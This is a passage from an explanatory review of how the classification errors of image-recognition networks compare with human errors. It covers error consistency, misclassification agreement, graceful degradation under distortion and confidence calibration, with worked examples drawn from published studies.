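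A positive kappa between people and models could therefore come from a shared way of seeing, or from dark, cluttered or badly cropped pictures being hard for any observer. Measuring kappa separately at each strength of distortion, as the 2021 comparison did, reduces the second effect but doesn't remove it, because images with the same amount of added noise still vary in difficulty.

### Shared errors and shared strategy

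Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors, which a high kappa would indicate, as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer programs that put lists in order by different procedures. Both return the same result for the same list, so nobody could tell from the output which one had run. Similarly, a network that failed on exactly the same images as people could still be using different features or processing them differently.

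The other half of their claim, that a shared strategy requires similar errors, holds only for errors that the strategy causes. People also make errors because they blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key. If two people recognise objects in the same way and make errors only through such lapses, their kappa will be near zero. Wolff and colleagues give this as a reason not to run the benchmark with longer viewing times, since people would make fewer mistakes and a larger share of them would be random. Errors are also random when images are so distorted that people are guessing. In the 2021 data, agreement between people often rose with moderate distortion and then fell as the distortion became severe.

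A low kappa is therefore most informative when the deciders are about equally accurate and people agree with one another on the same images. On the cue-conflict images in 2020, people did agree with one another, with a kappa of 0.33, but the deciders were not about equally accurate.

### How precisely the data rank the models

Until 2025, studies usually reported error consistency between people and models as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues supplied one by bootstrapping, a method that estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment used a fresh sample of images. For the 100-image example, it works as follows:

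1. Write the pair of results for each image (person right or wrong, model right or wrong) on a slip of paper.
2. Draw a slip at random, note it and put it back. Repeat until there are 100 draws, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa for these 100 draws.
4. Repeat the whole procedure thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappas.

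For the version with seven shared errors, the range would be roughly 0.15 to 0.6, so a kappa of 0.38 would show little more than that agreement is above chance. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 0.31 to 0.46.

Klein and colleagues also used their copying model to simulate pairs of deciders with a known kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 images, the 95% range was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 comparison. The ranges were widest when the deciders were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In those cases, small samples also gave estimates that were too low on average, because some resamples contained no errors by one of the deciders and so had a kappa of zero.

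They then reanalysed the 2021 data, in which each condition had between 160 and 640 images. They resampled the images 10,000 times and recalculated the final scores each time. These scores are averaged over people, distortions and sets, so they vary less than the scores for any single set. The main finding, that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, still held. CLIP's agreement with individual people was also significantly above chance in most conditions.

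Many of the differences between models were not robust to resampling, and every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the original and resampled rankings. Tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs stayed in the same order. The data are therefore enough to distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom, but not to separate neighbouring models such as the fifth and sixth.

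The problem also affects Brain-Score, a ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, which uses the same human data as one of its tests. A CLIP model was again first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. This result is less exact because Brain-Score doesn't store models' answers to individual images. Klein and colleagues had to simulate those answers, using the middle of the possible range as a guess at each model's accuracy.

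The accuracy problem also affects the remaining gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues show that people's accuracies were closer to one another than to the models', so higher kappas between people were to be expected. Bootstrapping the images measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of them, but it doesn't correct for this mismatch. It also doesn't show how much the scores would change with different people, and most sets had only four or five participants.

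A comparison between people and models is less affected by any one person's lapses if it uses the share of people who got each item right, rather than whether a single person did. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does this with ten observers per item in tests of how models group visual elements, although ten people still give only a rough estimate for each item.

Klein and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers from each decider and using images on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. It is becoming difficult to meet that accuracy target for people and models at once. Blurred and noisy photographs are common on the web, so models trained on web images have already learned from pictures similar to those in the older tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are more artificial, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic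 of other pictures, and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best participants, even though people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. Making the images hard enough for the models to fail can leave people guessing, and Xu and colleagues found that people's agreement with one another changes markedly with the level of distortion. A fair human reference therefore has to come from images of matched difficulty.

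## Whether they give the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a truck as agreeing, because both are wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that two deciders must give the same answer if both are right and different answers if only one is. Their answers can either match or differ only when both are wrong.

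They compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may both have found it hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

### Misclassification agreement

Xu and colleagues proposed two measures that take the wrong answers into account. One of them, misclassification agreement, compares the answers image by image:

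1. Discard every image that either decider got right. The remaining images are the joint errors.
2. Count how often each combination of answers occurs among the joint errors.
3. Divide the number of matching answers by the number of joint errors to get the observed agreement, $p_o$.
4. For each class, multiply its share of one decider's answers by its share of the other's. The sum of these products is the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$.
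5. Correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, as in error consistency:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a model have 50 joint errors, with these answers:

| Person's answer | Model: cat | Model: dog | Model: deer | Model: horse | Model: bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deer | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
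| Bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The matching answers on the diagonal add up to 30 out of 50, so the observed agreement is 0.60. Each decider gave each of the five answers ten times, a share of 0.2, so chance agreement is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. Misclassification agreement is therefore (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

The correction matters more when both deciders favour the same answer. If each had answered "dog" on 70% of the joint errors and each of three other classes on 10%, chance agreement would be 0.52, and 30 matches would give a score of only 0.17.

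Fifty joint errors give only a rough estimate. For a score of 0.50, the 95% range is about 0.33 to 0.67. Two deciders that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would need about 5,000 images to produce 50 joint errors.

A positive score also doesn't prove that two deciders respond alike to particular pictures. Suppose half the joint errors are on cats and half on trucks. Each decider labels 80% of these cats as dogs and the rest as deer, and 80% of the trucks as automobiles and the rest as ships, choosing independently each time. Their answers match on 68% of the joint errors, compared with the 34% expected from how often they give each of the four answers, so the score is 0.52. All of this agreement comes from a shared tendency to confuse the same classes.

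### Comparing patterns of confusion

Xu and colleagues' other measure, class-level error similarity, compares these tendencies directly. For each true class, it takes all of a decider's wrong answers and calculates the share that went to each other class. It then compares the two deciders' shares, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

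This is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it stays finite when one decider never uses a class. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The class-level error divergence is the weighted average over the true classes,

$$\mathrm{CLED} = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the two deciders' combined errors that fall on class $i$. Class-level error similarity is $1/(1+\mathrm{CLED})$.

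Suppose a person who mislabels a cat answers "dog" 80% of the time and "deer" 20%. A model that mislabels a cat answers "dog" 40% of the time, "deer" 20% and "truck" 40%. The divergence for cats is 0.25. If cats account for 60% of all errors and the person and the model make identical kinds of mistakes on every other class, the overall divergence is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and the similarity is 0.87.

The 2024 paper used the divergence only as a step towards the similarity score, but Xu and colleagues report it directly in their 2026 study of distorted images. The divergence is easier to interpret because it runs from 0 to 1, while the similarity runs from 1 down to 0.5, so a similarity of 0.6 is close to the worst possible score. The main text of the 2024 paper also gives a version that weights each class by its number of errors rather than its share of them. With those weights, a larger test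 set would lower the similarity even if the pattern of mistakes stayed the same.

Neither form requires the two deciders to see the same images. A table of how often each class was mistaken for each other class is enough, so researchers can use old experiments that published nothing more detailed. They can also compare people's mistakes on blurred photographs with their mistakes on noisy ones. But two deciders can have identical patterns of mistakes without ever failing on the same image.

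Both forms also need a fair number of errors in each class. For each true class, Xu and colleagues add half an imaginary error to every possible answer, so that shares aren't based on very few answers. With 16 classes, that makes eight imaginary errors per true class. If a person mistook two cats for dogs and a model mistook two cats for trucks, the divergence for cats would be about 0.10, instead of 1 without the imaginary errors. The imaginary errors can therefore make deciders with few mistakes look alike.

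| Measure | Images it uses | Same images needed? | Least reliable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | All | Yes | Accuracies differ greatly, or errors are rare |
| Misclassification agreement | Those both deciders get wrong | Yes | Joint errors are rare |
| Class-level error similarity or divergence | Those either decider gets wrong | No | Some classes have few errors |

### What the measures add to error consistency

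Xu and colleagues tested their measures on 14 of the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison. They also compared models with one another on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that are difficult for existing models, and on two collections of kitchen videos in which the task was to name the activity.

In the data that included people, pairs of models were the most similar, followed by pairs of people, and a person and a model were generally the least similar. On photographs restyled as paintings, misclassification agreement was much lower between two people than between most pairs of models, but error consistency didn't show this difference. People agreed fairly well on which of these images were hard, but they agreed less than models did on which wrong label to give them.

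The relationship between the two measures depended on how the researchers grouped the data. Within 16 of the 17 sets of images and videos, pairs with higher error consistency also tended to have higher misclassification agreement, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.94. The exception was a set with an average accuracy of 98.1%, which left very few joint errors to compare. But the correlation was −0.23 when the researchers pooled all the altered images, and −0.29 when they pooled the other three sets.

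Differences in image difficulty probably explain the reversal. Pairs with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted images, while pairs with the opposite combination came mostly from easy ones. A score on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of how a different pair would compare on another set.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether models that make the same mistakes process images similarly inside. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in another. The correlation between misclassification agreement and CKA was between 0.41 and 0.89 on every set except the very easy one, where it was 0.08. Class-level error similarity correlated with CKA less consistently, from 0.08 on a video collection with very uneven class sizes to 0.87.

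However, error consistency, the older measure, did at least as well. Its correlations with CKA ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, and it correlated more strongly than misclassification agreement on 13 of the 17 sets. Some of this advantage may come from accuracy, since similar networks tend to be about equally accurate, which allows a higher kappa. Misclassification agreement did better in some cases. On ImageNet-A, it showed more clearly that the Inception network differed from other convolutional networks, as CKA also indicated.

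All these comparisons of internal activity were between models. Xu and colleagues expect the results to hold for people, but they had no brain recordings to test this. High misclassification agreement between a person and a model is direct evidence that they make the same mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they process images in the same way.

The 2024 paper also suggests using class-level error similarity as an extra training signal to teach a network to make more human-like mistakes. It doesn't report any attempt to do this, so there is no evidence yet that it would work. Training this way would also require modifying the measure, because it uses counts of wrong answers, which change in whole-number steps, while ordinary training relies on quantities that change smoothly with the network's weights.

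### People and networks on CIFAR-10

At AAAI 2025, a major AI conference, Liu, Wei and colleagues presented *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, which compares three sets of human labels with thirteen classifiers. The labels came from CIFAR-N, for which crowd workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image three times. The researchers trained the classifiers on 40,000 of these images with the human labels, mistakes included, using thirteen methods designed to cope with faulty labels. They tested the classifiers on another 10,000. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90.0%, and that of the human labels from 81.9% to 82.8%.

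When two classifiers were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong class. Pairs of people, and pairs of one person and one classifier, did so less often. Liu and colleagues concluded that people and machines make significantly different mistakes.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix support a narrower conclusion, that the classifiers' mistakes were distinctive mainly in how closely they resembled one another. Liu and colleagues compared how often each kind of pair gave the same wrong answer. Pairs of classifiers did so far more often than pairs of people or mixed pairs of one classifier and one person, with p-values below one in a billion. Mixed pairs and pairs of people did not differ detectably (p = 0.97), so a classifier's mistakes resembled a person's about as much as another person's did.

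Carelessness may explain much of the low agreement involving people. Participants in CIFAR-10H, who had to pass attention checks, gave the official label about 95% of the time, compared with about 82% in CIFAR-N. Many of the extra mistakes in CIFAR-N were probably slips, which neither a classifier nor another person would repeat. Each of the three sets also combines labels from many workers, so one person's consistent habits could not show up across a whole set.

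Shared training could also have made the classifiers alike. Liu and colleagues retrained them on different sets of human labels and, separately, with a randomly chosen architecture for each. They scored how often both members of a pair were right or wrong together, with 0.5 meaning the two were unrelated. With varied architectures, pairs of classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.97, and human-classifier pairs scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Neither change removed the similarity between classifiers, but they all still learned from the same photographs, which other studies have found to be a major source of shared errors.

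People's accuracy also depended little on the classifiers' confidence. It rose by only 0.11 for each one-point rise in confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so people often did well where the classifiers were unsure. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a slope of 1.00 for the classifiers. That figure is suspect because the fitted line passes through zero to 15 decimal places. Real measurements would not fit so perfectly, so the calculation probably compared the classifiers' accuracy with itself.

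### Pairing people with machines

If a person and a classifier fail on different images, they could do better together. Liu and colleagues first calculated the best possible result, in which an ideal judge picks the right answer whenever either partner gives it. The table shows the results for a standard classifier with an accuracy of 84.96%. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

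| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Ideal joint accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.88% | 95.82% | 4.18% | 2.73% | 0.11 |
| Majority of three people | 90.97% | 97.13% | 2.87% | 1.36% | 0.14 |
| Another classifier | 89.95% | 92.34% | 7.66% | 1.51% | 0.56 |

The person was less accurate than the second classifier but complemented the first classifier better, because the person was right on more of the images that the first classifier missed. The two classifiers both got the same image wrong about five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For the person and the first classifier, it was only about one and a half times as often.

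No ideal judge exists in practice, so Liu and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses the classifier's answer unless its confidence falls below a threshold, in which case it uses the person's. A threshold of 0.6 worked well. Adding a person improved accuracy more than adding the best available classifier, which helped only marginally. The researchers chose the threshold using the test images, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new ones.

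These results show that people can complement classifiers trained on the same photographs, but other machines might too. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues improved accuracy by pairing networks trained on different data, without an ideal judge. Liu and colleagues suggest building classifiers that make more human-like mistakes to take the person's place in a human-classifier pair, even if those classifiers are less accurate at first.

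### Predicting a network's mistake

People can sometimes tell which wrong answer a network will give, even when they would not give it themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using images designed to make a network err. Some adversarial images are photographs with small changes. Others, called fooling images, look like meaningless patterns to people but are classified by a network as familiar objects.

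In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 fooling images one at a time. For each image, they tried to pick out the network's label from a pair in which the other label was taken at random from another image in the set. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone also found reliable agreement for other kinds of adversarial image, including altered photographs, handwritten digits and 3D objects. They concluded that people rely on some of the same features as networks, or at least can when asked.

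However, people can predict a mistake without making it, as a teacher does when predicting a pupil's wrong answer to a sum. A person might see black and yellow stripes and guess that a network would label the picture "school bus" rather than "penguin", without thinking that it shows a bus. If asked what the picture shows, the same person would probably say "stripes".

Prediction is also much easier than naming because there are only two options. If people noticed a useful clue in 48% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would be right 74% of the time. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options, the same clue might leave dozens of plausible labels. The 74% therefore can't be compared with misclassification agreement, which requires both deciders to give the same wrong answer to the same question.

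Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) also questioned how general the result is. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they reanalysed data from an earlier study of this kind and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than previously reported, and depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment. For some well-known ways of making adversarial images, people showed no agreement with networks. Some fooling images evidently contain clues that people can use, but people can't reliably predict a network's mistakes in general.

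A more direct test for shared mistakes is whether adversarial changes to an image also affect what people see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that they can. But the effect on people is much smaller than the effect on a network, which may confidently call a slightly altered picture of an elephant a clock.

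## What graceful degradation means and how it is measured

A system degrades gracefully if it gets worse little by little as its inputs get worse, instead of working well up to some point and then collapsing. For a classifier, the term combines three claims:

- Accuracy falls gradually as the inputs get harder.
- Wrong answers stay sensible, so that they resemble the ones people give.
- Confidence falls along with accuracy.

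A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The table shows four invented models that classify photographs with no blur, some blur and heavy blur, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy | Usual mistakes under heavy blur | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | A similar animal or vehicle | 0.94, 0.79, 0.57 |
| B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | "Bottle", whatever the picture shows | 0.94, 0.79, 0.57 |
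| C | 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 | A similar animal or vehicle | 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 |
| D | 0.95, 0.40, 0.10 | A similar animal or vehicle | 0.94, 0.42, 0.13 |

Only model A satisfies all three. Models B and C are as accurate as A at every level of blur, so a graph of accuracy against blur looks the same for A, B and C. Model D's accuracy and confidence both collapse, so someone who disregarded unsure answers would avoid most of model D's mistakes but accept nearly all of model C's.

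### People as the model of graceful degradation

A group at Princeton University wrote about graceful degradation in two papers in 2019. *Human uncertainty improves object classification* (Peterson, Battleday and Griffiths, 2019) called it "a striking feature of human categorization abilities", meaning that people still recognise things fairly well as images become less familiar or more distorted. The paper said that convolutional networks do not show the same pattern. The group's longer paper, which introduced CIFAR-10H, applied the term to models. It argued that a model's two most probable classes affect both how gracefully its generalisation degrades and what it guesses when it is wrong.

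Neither paper measured how people's accuracy declines. The participants saw only ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and only the networks were tested on unfamiliar ones. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had published more direct evidence a year earlier in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They distorted photographs in twelve ways, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation, and collected 82,880 answers, with five or six participants in most of the experiments. As in the group's later experiments, people saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) classified the same kinds of image.

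In the 2018 tests, people and networks did about equally well when colours were changed. People did slightly better on low contrast and much better on blur, rotation and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. By 2021 the best models had overtaken people on most such tests.

People's and networks' mistakes also diverged as the images got worse. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers each person or network gave. The test sets contained equal numbers of images from 16 categories. Using every category equally often gives the maximum entropy of 4 bits, and always giving the same answer gives 0. Answering "bottle" 90% of the time and spreading the rest evenly would give about 0.9 bits. People kept using all the categories about equally often, while the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few. Under strong uniform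 noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image, and under another distortion it mostly answered "dog" or "bird".

Entropy can reveal a collapse into one category, but it can't show whether the answers are sensible, because random guessing also scores 4 bits. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) uses the same data to compare, for each pair of categories, how often people or networks mistook the first for the second with how often they did the reverse. Where the two rates differed, the average gap was about 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. The networks' mistakes were concentrated in a few categories, which changed with the distortion.

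Every participant's own average gap was under 5 points, so this difference doesn't come from pooling several people's answers. Caglar and colleagues also found that people had gaps in more pairs of categories than networks did (71% against 54%). That result is less secure because it counts even the smallest gap, so it depends on the number of answers. Fifteen newer models, including some that rank high on error consistency, such as CLIP, were no closer to people on either measure.

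Caglar and colleagues also propose a single number, curvature, for how gracefully a system degrades. From a table of the system's confusions, they infer how large a penalty each confusion carries for the system. They then calculate a curve showing how its errors would grow if its answers carried less and less information about the image. Curvature is low if the errors grow steadily, which counts as graceful degradation, and high if they grow suddenly. Each curve is calculated from answers at one level of distortion, so it shows a predicted decline rather than an observed one. Curvature also closely followed accuracy in their data, and it is not yet clear how much it adds.

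A gradual decline under one distortion is weak evidence about another. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks directly on distorted images, and these beat people on the distortions they had learned. With a moderate amount of uniform noise, people were right 46% of the time and a network trained on that noise was right more than 70% of the time. Two other networks each learned eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out. The type left out was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) for the other. The two types look much alike to people, but the networks were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the type they had not learned, where guessing would give 6%.

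Changing the training images can make a network's accuracy decline in a more human-like way, without changing its design. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became clear, imitating the development of sight from birth to age 25. As test images became blurrier, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy dropped sharply, while the new network's roughly followed that of 20 people. This comparison covers only accuracy, so the new network and the people could still have made different mistakes.

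### A scale based on human difficulty

Blur settings and contrast percentages have no common unit, so researchers who compare distortions have to decide which strength of one corresponds to which strength of another. Xu and colleagues (2026) placed all distortions on one scale according to how much they lower human accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison, which gave them 65 conditions. Each condition is one distortion at one strength, tested with four participants.

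The calculation first converts each participant's accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. (A network's raw scores are also called logits, but these are computed from human accuracy.) Accuracies on clear images cluster just below 1, and the conversion spreads them out. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the logit by 0.75, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 lowers it by only 0.20.

The score for a condition is Glass's delta, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

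$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the mean logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. Suppose people's accuracy is 0.95 on undistorted images and 0.75 on distorted ones, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.10, so the score is (1.10 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.7.

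Cohen's d, a more common measure, divides by a spread that combines both groups. If distortion affected some participants much more than others and raised the spread to 1.5, Cohen's d would be only −1.7, even though the average loss was the same. Xu and colleagues chose Glass's delta to avoid this.

The logits of their 28 accuracy scores on undistorted images have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89, and a standard deviation of 0.28. We can interpret the scores by putting these values into the formula, assuming that all four participants in a condition are equally accurate.

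| Accuracy on distorted images | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −7.6 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 0.06 (guessing among 16 categories) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Every condition has the same reference mean and spread, so the score is the mean logit in different units and ranks conditions in the same order. The important choice is to measure distortion by its effect on people. By this standard, a blur setting of 5 matches a setting of 1 for high-pass filtering, which keeps fine edges and removes broad areas of light and dark. The two kinds of image look very different, but people find them about equally hard.

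This scale can't show whether human accuracy falls gradually, because human accuracy determines each condition's place on it. Showing that requires a graph of accuracy against a physical setting, such as the amount of blur. The steepness of that curve still depends on how the settings are spaced, so the useful comparison is between people and models on the same images.

### Four regimes of difficulty

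Xu and colleagues then sorted the conditions into groups by fitting the scores with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats a set of numbers as a blend of several bell curves. Two standard criteria for choosing the number of curves both gave four. "OOD" in the names stands for out-of-distribution.

| Regime | How well people recognise the images |
|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as undistorted images |
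| Near-OOD (mild distortion) | Moderately less well |
| Far-OOD (severe distortion) | Much less well, but better than guessing |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than guessing |

The extreme regime contains the 11 conditions in which people did not do significantly better than chance, such as a contrast of 1%. Xu and colleagues left these out when they ranked the models. The 2021 comparison had similarly left out conditions in which people were mostly guessing, but it averaged the remaining mild and severe conditions together.

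The groups at the two ends are easy to explain because accuracy can't rise much above its level on clear images or stay far below chance. The line between mild and severe distortion is less certain. Xu and colleagues describe the far regime as diffuse, probably because few conditions fall in that range. The grouping also depends on which distortion strengths the original experimenters chose, so a different selection could move the line.

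### How people's mistakes change with difficulty

Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly degraded picture can contain a "false lead" that points several people towards the same wrong category. Under severe distortion, agreement about which images were hard declined slowly, while agreement on the wrong answer fell faster. Under extreme distortion, both nearly disappeared. If a "sensible" mistake is one that other people would make too, human mistakes stay sensible only up to some level of distortion.

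The type of distortion also mattered. Mild blur and mild uniform noise produced similar agreement on which images were hard, but the noise produced much more agreement on which wrong answer to give. At 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well about which images they could recognise and very little about what the others showed. People still shared some wrong answers under severe blur, but a faint image may disappear and leave nothing to suggest a particular mistake.

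Xu and colleagues also used class-level error divergence to compare people's patterns of confusion between categories. These patterns were more alike across conditions of similar difficulty than across conditions with the same type of distortion. The difference between grouped and ungrouped conditions was 0.60 standard deviations when they grouped by difficulty and 0.16 when they grouped by type. They acknowledge that some of the similarity may arise only because people make so few errors under mild distortion.

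### Which models fail like people

The study tested 31 models: 13 convolutional networks, nine vision transformers and nine vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. It counted EfficientNet as one of the nine transformers, but EfficientNet is a convolutional network. For each condition, Xu and colleagues averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. If a model scores 0.30 and 0.20 with people, and people score 0.50 and 0.30 with one another, the ratio is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63.

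Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks both had significantly higher ratios than transformers. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and transformers both had significantly higher ratios than convolutional networks. Vision-language models were thus the most consistently human-like. The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but the reported tests, the abstract and the discussion all support the order given here.

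Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on texture, the fine surface detail that convolutional networks rely on heavily. Mild distortion leaves much of the texture intact, and people may use it too. Severe distortion destroys it, but transformers depend on texture less and can still use the coarse shapes that remain.

Differences in accuracy probably account for some of the reversal. The regimes match conditions by how hard they are for people, but the same images may be far harder or easier for a model. If people are right on half of a set of severely blurred images and a convolutional network is right on 10%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.20. For a transformer that is right on 45%, the limit is 0.90. Convolutional networks scored close to zero on error consistency under severe blur and noise, but they also had very low misclassification agreement under severe distortion. That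 measure has no such limit, so their wrong answers were in fact unlike people's.

The study can't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training, because the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet and the vision-language models on far larger datasets. CLIP models with a convolutional image network were more human-like under mild than severe distortion, which suggests that design has some effect.

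No family of models reached the human–human ceiling in either regime. The gap was clearest in error consistency, where pairs of people scored higher than almost every model. Under mild distortion, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, meaning that when they and people both failed on an image, they often gave the same wrong answer. But these models and people failed on different images more often than two people did.

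The human data in these comparisons are imprecise because each condition had only four participants. If the participants' logits had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their mean would be 0.25, or about 0.9 on the difficulty scale, enough to move a condition near a boundary into another regime. Four people also form only six pairs, so each condition's ceiling is a rough estimate. The significance tests compare groups of models and don't account for uncertainty in the human answers. They are good evidence that the families differ in how closely they match these participants, but weaker evidence about people in general.

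### Does confidence fall too?

The 2018 and 2021 experiments recorded which category people chose, but not how sure they were, so neither they nor Xu and colleagues' study can test the claim about confidence. Other studies have tested it on models alone. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stayed at least 87% accurate under compression, blur, glare, tilting and loss of resolution. When the photographs were very dark and noisy, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

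The model's stated confidence was 0.87 on those dark pictures, almost the same as on clear ones. The probability it assigned to its own answers, a separate measure of confidence, fell by only 0.06. Nobody tested people on these pictures, which may have been too dark for anyone to recognise. If so, the model's loss of accuracy was unavoidable, but its confidence should still have fallen. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling fitted to clear pictures, which worsened the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on the darkest ones.

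Ferdous reports that on the other pictures these internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. The evidence is weak because the model made very few mistakes, with only one on the clear pictures.

A larger test shows how an accuracy curve can hide changes in individual answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions about images degraded in 19 ways at five strengths. Average accuracy fell from 52% to 45%, because 12% of answers went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. The researchers chose questions whose answers tend to change when the image gets worse, so such changes would be rarer on an ordinary test.

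They also measured the gap between confidence and correctness, which is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one. When a right answer became wrong, the gap grew by 0.68 on average. The gap on the clear image can't be negative, so the models' confidence in these new mistakes averaged at least 0.68. On questions they still got right, their confidence fell by only about 0.02.

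Some models' confidence hardly varies at all. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on a set of questions about images, but answered 55.6% of them correctly. Calculating confidence from very short answers may be partly responsible.

Models are also poor at predicting their own decline. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models three example questions of a given difficulty and asked how many of 100 such questions they would answer correctly. Of 27 open models, 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy on pictures with 21 to 50 objects as on pictures with one to three, but the accuracy of all 27 fell by more than they had predicted. On some other kinds of degradation, most models predicted too large a drop. The average decline of the other open models predicted nearly every model's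 results better than the model's own prediction did. Proprietary models predicted their declines better than open models did, but no better than that average.

People's confidence doesn't always follow their accuracy. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes experiments in which stronger stimuli made people more confident even when their accuracy stayed the same. The study found the same effect in three convolutional networks. A model whose confidence followed its accuracy exactly would therefore be better calibrated than people but less human-like. To find out whether a model's confidence declines as a person's does, researchers would need to ask people how sure they are about the same distorted images the model is given.

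## Training models toward human-like mistakes

Ordinary training on hard labels isn't designed to produce human-like mistakes, so any resemblance is a by-product. Researchers have tried to increase the resemblance by training networks on human answers, and by training them to model what images look like as well as classify them.

### Learning from the spread of human answers

Peterson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H for training as well as testing. They trained two versions of each of eight convolutional network designs on the same pictures, one with hard labels and one with the distributions of human answers. Both versions minimised cross-entropy, so the first learned only to raise its probability for the official class, while the second did best by matching the share of people who chose each class.

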